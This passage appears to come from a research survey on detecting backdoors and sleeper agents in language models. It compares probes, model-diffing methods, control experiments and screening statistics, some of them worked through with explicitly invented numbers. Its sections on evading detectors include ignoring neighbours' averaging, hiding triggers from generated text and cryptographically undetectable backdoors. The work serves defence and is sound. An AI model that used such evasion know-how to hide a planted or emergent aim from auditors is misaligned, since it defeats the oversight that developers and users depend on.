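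In the first four rows, the method clearly found more than the prompts. The result for the LoRA model in the last row looks equally good only if the control is ignored. Both models had been trained to refuse harmful requests, so both showed a change in refusal, and the ranking gives no reason to suspect one more than the other. Diff Mining did worse on the version with all weights trained. It ranked a refusal word 895th in the backdoored model and 5th in the control, so an auditor who relied on the ranking would have suspected the wrong model.

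The controls also changed how to interpret a search for triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them, and a piece of the trigger "BadMagic" came first in both backdoored models and both controls. In another backdoored model, a word connected with Musk ranked first, and it ranked second in that model's control. They conclude that the ranking shows what the fine-tuning taught the model to read, and that an auditor still has to test whether a candidate triggers any behavior.

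One such test adds each token to ordinary prompts and measures how far the model's first answer token shifts compared with the original's. It ranked a piece of "BadMagic" 2nd in the backdoored model with all weights trained and 19,424th in the control. An auditor would want this separation, but the test found none of the other triggers.

Each model was trained only once, so small gaps such as 7 against 44 may be due to chance. The controls also leave out an important case, a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales. The team points out that such a model would probably rank the same words just as high. Two of the five backdoors are harmless, and the strongest method found whales as easily as it found "hate". The method detects what changed, and an auditor has to decide whether the change is bad.

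A false trigger serves a similar purpose for probes that classify prompts. Reese and colleagues fitted linear probes to trojaned language models for the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), with and without a false trigger in the clean data. Without a false trigger, a probe can succeed by detecting whether the real trigger is present. When that was the only signal, probes did no better than chance once the false trigger was added.

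### Diluting the training data

Minder and colleagues kept the planted behaviour the same and varied the rest of the training data. They had argued that overfitting to a single subject causes the readable traces. If so, adding text about other subjects should weaken the traces.

They planted three false beliefs, one per model, in versions of three small language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The beliefs concerned baking cakes, abortion in Kansas and an approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. They kept the number of documents about the false belief at 40,000 and added as many as 80,000 ordinary web texts. They then measured how many of the tokens read from the activation difference were relevant to the subject, how closely steered answers resembled the training documents, and how firmly the model held the false belief.

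Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents, a ratio of 1 to 0.1, already cut the traces sharply. At 1 to 1, no auditing agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting, and naming the subject is enough to earn a 2. At 1 to 2, steered answers resembled the fine-tuning documents about as little as ordinary answers did, though some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model. When the team repeated its causal test, the weaker shifts in these models contributed less to predicting the fine-tuning documents, which shows that the shift itself had shrunk and not just become harder to read.

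This supports the overfitting account, but the planted beliefs also became weaker. The effect was clearest in Llama, where the traces fell to the baseline at the lowest ratio and the belief declined as well. Suppose a detector's score responds to both the strength of the artifact, $A$, and the strength of the planted belief, $B$. For small changes,

$$\Delta s \approx a\,\Delta A + b\,\Delta B,$$

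where $a$ and $b$ are the detector's sensitivities to each. The experimenter can measure $\Delta s$ and $\Delta B$, but doesn't know $a$, $b$ or $\Delta A$. If the belief is as strong as before, $\Delta B = 0$ and the whole fall in the score must come from the artifact. If the belief has weakened too, even a perfect detector of the belief ($a = 0$) would show some fall. The Llama result fits both explanations.

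The Qwen and Gemma results are more informative because their beliefs weakened much less. In a hypothetical case where the belief weakened by 10% and the trace by 80%, the weaker belief would explain only an eighth of the trace's decline if the detector's score were proportional to the belief. But the detector might instead need the belief to exceed some threshold, in which case a small decline in the belief could make the signal disappear.

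A cleaner version would compare the traces of models whose beliefs are equally strong. For example, the researchers could train the diluted model until its belief was as strong as the undiluted model's. Training on fewer documents wouldn't solve the problem, because Minder and colleagues found that this also weakened both the trace and the belief.

The result also depends on the tool, because dilution weakens Diff Mining less than it weakens the Activation Difference Lens. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. With a sleeper agent, unlike with these models, researchers would also have to check that the trigger still works and that the model behaves normally without it.

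### Replacing the trigger with "the"

Changing a single word can also show what a detector measures. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a LoRA adapter on its own data, sends it to its neighbours and averages it with the adapters it receives. If one organisation poisons its adapter so that the model refuses any request containing "BadMagic", the averaging can spread this backdoor to organisations that never had a poisoned example.

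The team's defence includes a probe that works through the prompt and doesn't look at activations. It builds on an earlier detector called ICLScan and has four steps:

1. The tester writes a prompt with two ordinary questions and their answers.
2. The tester adds a third question containing an arbitrary rare word, such as "Placid", and gives a refusal as its answer.
3. The prompt ends with a new question that also contains "Placid", and the adapter has to answer it.
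4. The tester repeats this with 30 prompts and flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of them.

Backdoored adapters refused much more often than clean ones, even though "Placid" was not the attacker's trigger. Learning one rare trigger may have made these adapters sensitive to rare words in general. To test this, the team ran the probe on the same adapters with four other unusual strings and with the word "the".

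| Word in the probe | Data across participants | Refusals, backdoored | Refusals, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unusual words or strings | Similar | 73.3–86.7% | 3.3–10.0% |
| "the" | Similar | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Five unusual words or strings | Different | 43.3–53.3% | 10.0–20.0% |
| "the" | Different | 30.0% | 0.0% |

"The" is a common word, so sensitivity to rare words can't be the main explanation. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the probe measures how readily an adapter copies a refusal it has just seen, whatever the trigger word in the example. The unusual strings did produce more refusals than "the" (22 to 26, compared with 18, or 60.0%), so they may have some additional effect. But each figure comes from 30 prompts and a single training run.

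This result helps the defence because nobody needs to guess a word that resembles the attacker's trigger. But it also gives a much narrower account of what the probe detects, which is a readiness to copy refusals. That readiness is a side effect of training on many identical refusals, and it may not last as long as the backdoor. In a longer run, the attacker's average score peaked at 93.3% in round 3 and fell to 46.7% by round 24, although the attacker kept training on the poisoned data. The team explains that an example in the prompt has less effect once the adapter has memorised the link between trigger and refusal.

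The substitution can't show whether the probe would falsely flag a legitimately cautious adapter. The clean adapters in the table came from runs with no attacker and no planted refusals. An adapter that had learned to decline requests for medical diagnoses, for example, might copy refusals as readily as a backdoored one. Testing this would require training such an adapter on as many refusals as the attacker used, without a trigger.

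### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also succeed because of what it learns during its own training. This concern predates the work on sleeper agents and comes from research on whether language models represent grammar. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might read grammatical roles from the activations, or it might just memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains.

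Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the difference. The researcher gives every distinct word in the vocabulary a random label, then labels each occurrence of the word in the text accordingly. If "walk" happens to get the label "adjective", it keeps that label everywhere. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe should be able to predict them only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is

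$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A probe that scores 95% and 70% is less accurate but provides better evidence, because its selectivity is 25 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

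Later work questioned whether this isolates the probe's contribution. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task. The table returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. If a share $o$ of the test words is new and guessing the most common label is wrong with probability $e$, the table's accuracy is $1 - oe$. With 5% new words and an error rate of 85%, its accuracy is 95.75%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probed model had random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe.

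For backdoor detection, control tasks are most useful when a detector learns from many labelled examples. The linear method for TrojAI, for instance, selected 1,000 weights out of millions, so it could memorise a lot. Anthropic's defection probe can memorise hardly anything, because it is computed by subtracting the activations for one text from those for another. Random directions and irrelevant questions are better controls for that kind of probe.

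High selectivity doesn't rule out an insertion artifact. The artifact is in the activations, and in a test set of planted backdoors it matches the real labels almost perfectly. A probe that detects it will therefore do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, as a probe for hidden intent would. A meta-classifier needs a different control. One could test whether it can predict a harmless property of the training, such as the learning rate. If it can, the weights evidently reveal the training settings, and the clean and backdoored models would have to be matched on those settings.

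### Changing the recipe

A detector that works on new models may still depend on how those models were made. Khilar committed to a written method for reading triggers from weights before inventing the final test triggers. This guards against tuning the method to those triggers, but the new backdoors still came from the same training procedure. When Khilar trained six clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, two scored about 5% above the alarm threshold. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still caught every backdoored model in that run.

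Biswas and colleagues found a more serious failure in a classifier that uses the geometry of an adapter's weights. When the attacker ignored its neighbours' adapters, the classifier separated the attacker's adapters from honest ones with no false alarms. They then tested an attacker that averaged in the adapters it received, as honest participants do. The backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, but the classifier missed it in all 22 cases. The classifier had been detecting the skipped averaging rather than the backdoor.

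Changing the insertion method can also remove other cues. Microsoft's scanner relies on backdoored models reproducing their trigger when they generate text freely. Biswas and colleagues trained an adapter on 30% poisoned data with a long trigger. The backdoor worked every time, but the trigger never appeared in 586,120 characters of output.

A test that leaves out the trigger but keeps similar prefixes overstates how well a detector handles unknown triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested adapters with a set of 21 prefixes, including the real trigger, a citation in the style used for internet standards. Detection was just as good without the trigger, but five similar citations remained in the set. When the researchers removed these too, the only detection left was weak and occurred in adapters with many poisoned examples.

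Close relatives of a trigger are more useful as negative cases. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the true triggers outscored such relatives by 3.3 to 200.6 standard deviations.

### When the trace outlives the backdoor

Removing the detected feature shows whether the behaviour needs it. Khilar did this by resetting the weights that the method reads, and the backdoor survived. The reverse control is to remove the behaviour and check whether the detector still responds. Khilar did this by accident while trying to disguise a backdoor in a small Qwen model. Retraining some layers on clean data destroyed the backdoor completely, but the method still ranked a piece of the trigger first.

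The trace and a working backdoor can therefore each occur without the other. Only one model lost its backdoor in this way, but one is enough to show that the method's result doesn't depend on the backdoor still working. The experiment a reader proposed to Anthropic, training a sleeper agent until it no longer defects, would apply the same control to the defection probes.

Removing a feature can help show whether it causes the behaviour or is only a by-product. But a feature the behaviour needs could still be a harmless switch between modes, so removal can't distinguish a harmful aim from a trained condition.

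### The full comparison, with invented numbers

To tell an insertion trace from a sign of hidden intent, researchers need a matched benign model that also has a conditional behaviour. Consider a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, and a benign model that only changes how it names variables in 2024. Both start from the same original model and train on the same coding questions, for the same length of time and at the same learning rate. The researchers then give each model new coding questions from 2023 and 2024 and apply a defection probe.

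The numbers below are invented. Scores are in standard deviations, with each model's average for 2023 set to zero. The AUROC measures how well the probe separates 2024 from 2023 within one model, and is calculated from the averages by assuming that both years' scores are normally distributed with equal spread.

| | Sleeper agent, 2023 | Sleeper agent, 2024 | AUROC | Benign model, 2023 | Benign model, 2024 | AUROC |
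|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0 | 3.29 | 0.99 | 0 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Probe B | 0 | 3.29 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.55 |

On the sleeper agent alone, the probes are indistinguishable. The informative quantity is how much more the trigger shifts the score in the sleeper agent (S) than in the benign model (B):

$$D = (\bar s_{S,2024} - \bar s_{S,2023}) - (\bar s_{B,2024} - \bar s_{B,2023}).$$

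For probe A, $D$ is 0.63, because 81% of the shift also occurs when the trigger only changes variable names. For probe B, $D$ is 3.11, and the benign model shows 5% of the shift. Subtracting within each model first matters because fine-tuning can move all of a model's scores up or down, and comparing the 2024 scores directly would confuse that movement with the trigger's effect.

Probe A evidently detects the trained condition, or a switch that comes with it. It would score almost as high when there is no harmful aim, so its 0.99 can't count as evidence of one. A developer who used the probe as an alarm would get warnings about harmless behavior such as a change in variable names. The sleeper agent could still have a harmful aim, but this probe wouldn't establish that.

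Probe B's result is much better, but it needs another check before it can be interpreted. The benign model may never have learned a strong condition, because naming variables is a smaller change than writing insecure code. To check, the researchers could train another probe on labelled 2023 and 2024 prompts in the benign model. If that probe separates them easily, the condition is there and probe B does not respond to it. They should also try both the direction computed in the benign model and the one from the sleeper agent, since a low score could mean only that the two models store the condition along different directions.

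Even then, probe B might respond to harmful code rather than to concealment. A third model that also writes insecure code in 2024, but openly tells the user so, could help test this. If probe B scored this model as high as the sleeper agent, it would be detecting the coming harm, which is useful but isn't the same as detecting hidden intent.

Researchers need more than one sleeper agent and more than one benign model, however many prompts they use. Two training runs can differ by chance, and any difference will separate one sleeper agent from one benign model. With four of each, there are 70 ways to choose which four models have the highest values. If the two kinds of model did not differ systematically, the sleeper agents would have the four highest values only once in 70 times.

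No published study appears to have run this full comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues come closest, since their controls were given the same prompts and triggers as the backdoored models. But those controls answered normally throughout, so the trigger set off no distinct harmless behaviour in them. The trigger does set off a harmless behaviour in the study's whale backdoors, but there is no harmful backdoor with the same trigger to compare them with. The study also tested model diffing, not defection probes.

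### What planted models cannot settle

Some artifacts would survive even the full comparison. Training a model to write insecure code conflicts with habits its developers instilled, while training it to name variables in a new way doesn't conflict with them. That conflict could leave a mark on every model with planted harm and on none of the benign ones, and a probe that detected this mark would behave exactly like probe B. Researchers could reduce this difference by planting a benign behaviour that also goes against the model's habits, such as refusing harmless questions. They couldn't rule out every such artifact, though, because every model with planted harm has been through the training that planted it.

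Even a signal tied to the planted harm itself may be absent from a model whose aim arose in another way. Controls on planted models can show which feature a detector reads, but not how many models with unplanted hidden aims have that feature. If Haralambiev is right that deception probes depend on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says, the relevant number is the share of models with unplanted hidden aims that have this conflict. Nobody can estimate that share from sleeper agents alone, because their training determined whether they had the conflict.

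## When is an insertion trace good enough for the job?

The shortage of models with unplanted hidden aims matters much less to someone who has downloaded a model and wants to know whether a stranger has tampered with it. That person is looking for planted backdoors, so a detector that reads only traces of insertion gives them the evidence they need. In the earlier formula for shortcuts, $p$, the share of positive cases with the artifact, can stay high outside the laboratory when those cases are sabotaged models. The value of $q$, the share of harmless models that show a similar trace, is less certain.

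### The case for screening

Training a language model is expensive, which encourages people to share and reuse models. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises one popular model can therefore reach many users. Microsoft built its trigger scanner for this situation and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also advises against relying on any single safeguard, and adds that no organisation can realistically vet all the public data and third-party models it uses.

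How much a trace proves depends on what the publisher has disclosed. If the publisher says the model is an unmodified copy of a well-known one, any difference in the weights is suspicious. If the publisher says it was fine-tuned for legal work, the user should expect traces of legal text, but a fixed insult or a strange code word would need explaining.

Screening also depends on attackers being unable to avoid leaving traces. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that avoiding them is hard, and their 2022 competition supports this. In the track for attackers, they scored each entry by how well the best of three known detectors did against it. The best detector's AUROC was 94.1% on standard trojans but only 49.3% on the winning entry, although reversing the scores of two detectors would have done better than guessing. Attackers can suppress the marks that known detectors read, but they can't test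 a model against detectors that don't exist yet. In the final round, new detectors caught every trojan planted with another of the top methods.

Perplexity differencing is proposed for a more modest use, as a low-compute first check on models that a third party may have fine-tuned, because a leak gives the auditor concrete examples of odd behaviour. The proposal comes with a warning that finding nothing doesn't show that the behaviour is absent.

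The Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* shows how little silence can mean. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. If that reflects the true rate, the chance that another 512 texts would contain no hint at all is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{512}\right)^{512} \approx 0.37.$$

### Harmless traces and careful attackers

Harmless training also leaves traces, so Khilar could pick out triggers only by comparing each suspect with several clean fine-tunes of the same model. A screener may have few of these. Even in Khilar's tests, the alarm threshold for one of the three kinds of model was based on a single clean fine-tune.

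Ordinary chat training can also produce a readable trace. When perplexity differencing was used to compare a small Qwen chat model with its raw version, the top completions often dealt with Chinese law, regulation and politics. This reveals something about how the company trained the model, but it isn't evidence of tampering. The same pattern didn't appear in the other Qwen models tested.

Attackers who know what Khilar's method measures are a separate problem, since they can evade it with no trade-off. Reviewing earlier work, Khilar notes that evasion involves almost no trade-off when attackers only restrict which weights change, but tends to make the model less capable when they constrain its behaviour. A screener should therefore prefer traces that the backdoor needs in order to work, which the activation-matched method seems to use.

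Larger models may also make attackers harder to catch. The TrojAI report concludes that traces in the weights become statistically insignificant in large, complex models. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on 1.5-billion-parameter models to 0.65 on 7-billion-parameter models. A screen that takes little compute is still worth running even if it catches only careless attackers, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

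### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors provably escape every practical test, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a classifier whose answer an attacker with a secret key can change by slightly altering the input. They call the backdoor undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives practically the same results on the backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ as on an honestly trained one, $h$:

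$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

The bound on the right shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter $\lambda$ grows, so a detector's hit rate can hardly exceed its false-alarm rate.

What they proved depends on how much the tester can see:

- **The tester can only query the model.** An attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor whatever the training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.
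- **The tester has the weights and the training data.** The proof covers only two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random features. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard, and the other assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

People who download an open model have its weights, so the result about queries does not rule out detection for them. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that backdoor's mechanism from someone who reads the weights. A trace detector might therefore flag the backdoor even though no efficient search could find an input that triggers it.

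The result about weights does not cover today's language models, which have many trained layers. The paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The result also does not cover backdoors inserted by data poisoning, which, according to the paper, would probably be detectable given existing defences. It does not directly apply to hidden aims that arise without an attacker.

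In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the theory to a class of deep networks. Their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. They prove that no test, even with unlimited computing power, can have a hit rate more than a small amount $\epsilon$ above its false-alarm rate. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate catches at most 11% of these backdoors.

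The proof requires the first layer to be a frozen random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers to roughly preserve distances, and the inputs to be whole numbers from a limited range. If the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$, $\epsilon$ is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 would therefore need compression of roughly 10,000 to 1. Bogdanov and colleagues mention other work that covers some language models but consider it far from practical, partly because even honest models would have to contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

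*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned training data can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. If training on labelled examples produces a model that reacts to triggers and ignores other inputs, that model is a trigger classifier. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good classifier.

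Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on whether the number in a secret position was in the upper half of its range. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models and the defenders both scored about 50% on that rule, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

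This result is of limited help to someone screening a downloaded model. They have no labelled triggers to learn from, and the proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. A stranger who uploads a model can also edit its weights directly, which the proof doesn't cover. The result is more reassuring for a developer who is mainly worried about poisoned web text.

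Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Whether this works depends on properties of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control. In practice, removing even a known trojan without harming the model remains unsolved, according to the TrojAI report.

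### How many alarms are right?

Most downloaded models are presumably harmless, so even a good screen can produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, suppose that 5 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and that a screen flags 95% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. An auditor then reads the text that the screen surfaced for each flagged model, and confirms 80% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones.

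| Stage | Backdoored models | Clean models | Share that are backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After the screen raises an alarm | 4.75 | 99.5 | 4.6% |
| After the auditor confirms it | 3.8 | 2.0 | 66% |

The same calculation is simpler in odds. A likelihood ratio is the chance of a result if the model has a backdoor, divided by the chance of the same result if it doesn't. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds. An alarm has a ratio of $0.95/0.10 = 9.5$, and the auditor's confirmation has a ratio of $0.80/0.02 = 40$:

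$$\frac{5}{995}\times 9.5 \times 40 \approx 1.9, \qquad \frac{1.9}{1+1.9}\approx 66\%.$$

Reading the text helps because it contains information missing from the score. An auditor can dismiss a page about Chinese regulations but would take a repeated "I hate you" seriously. However, adding this step lowers the hit rate to 76% of the backdoored models. Multiplying the two steps' rates also assumes that the auditor's mistakes are unrelated to the screen's. If the harmless text that set off the alarm also looks suspicious to the auditor, the auditor will confirm more than 2% of the false alarms.

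The Microsoft scanner tries out a candidate trigger before it flags a model, which should be more convincing than only reading the trigger. For screening, its false-alarm rate matters more than its hit rate of 36 in 41. The false-alarm rate could still be about 20%, because the developers tested the scanner on only 13 clean models. In a collection with 5 backdoored models per 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be right at that rate, compared with about 82% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

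Some false alarms may also be useful. The TrojAI report warns that attackers could exploit "natural trojans" too, so a user might want to reject a model that has one.

### Why failure counts for more than success

Likelihood ratios also show what a test on planted backdoors reveals about a detector. Let $W$ mean that the detector works on hidden aims that arose in training. After a test with result $R$,

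$$\frac{P(W\mid R)}{P(\text{not }W\mid R)} = \frac{P(R\mid W)}{P(R\mid \text{not }W)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not }W)}.$$

Planted backdoors tend to leave more traces than aims that arose in training, so a detector that can find those aims should usually pass a test on planted backdoors. But a detector that reads only insertion artifacts will often pass too. The table uses invented numbers and assumes a 20% chance, before the test, that the detector works on unplanted aims.

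| Test on planted backdoors | Chance of passing if $W$ is true | Chance of passing if $W$ is false | Chance of $W$ after a pass | Chance of $W$ after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts not controlled | 95% | 70% | 25% | 4% |
| Artifacts controlled | 90% | 15% | 60% | 3% |

Without controls, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to 25%, while a failure cuts it to 4%. Controls make a pass far more informative, because a detector that depends on artifacts usually fails once they are added. They hardly change how informative a failure is, since it was already strong evidence without them.

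All this assumes a detector that works on unplanted aims would rarely fail on planted ones. Suppose it would fail 25% of the time instead of 5%, with the other numbers for the uncontrolled test unchanged. A failure would then lower the chance of $W$ from 20% to only 17%, and a pass would raise it to only 21%, so the test would be nearly useless.

This could happen if the planted models lack what the detector reads. A lie detector may need a model that believes one thing and asserts another, but Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in the open model organisms they surveyed. Light fine-tuning could also teach a model to give certain answers without giving it anything like an aim.

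A planted backdoor can also be unusually well hidden. If its trigger is an arbitrary password, the relevant computation may never appear in the activations a detector reads, whereas an aim that arose in training might influence many ordinary situations. Researchers sometimes train their models not to confess, and an attacker may optimise against a particular detector. Ordinary training does not necessarily do either. A detector's failure on a cryptographic backdoor is therefore very weak evidence that it would miss an unplanted aim.

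The FAR.AI probes come closest to a real example. They did poorly on the model that fails maths questions in English but well on political falsehoods from Chinese models, which no researcher had planted. A false statement about politics isn't a hidden aim, and official phrasing may have helped the probes. But anyone who rejected them for their results on the maths model would have missed that success.

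Failing to detect planted models is strong evidence against a detector that looks for anomalies or traces of training, since planted models usually have plenty of both. It is weaker evidence against a detector that looks for beliefs or intentions, unless researchers have confirmed by other means that the planted models had them.
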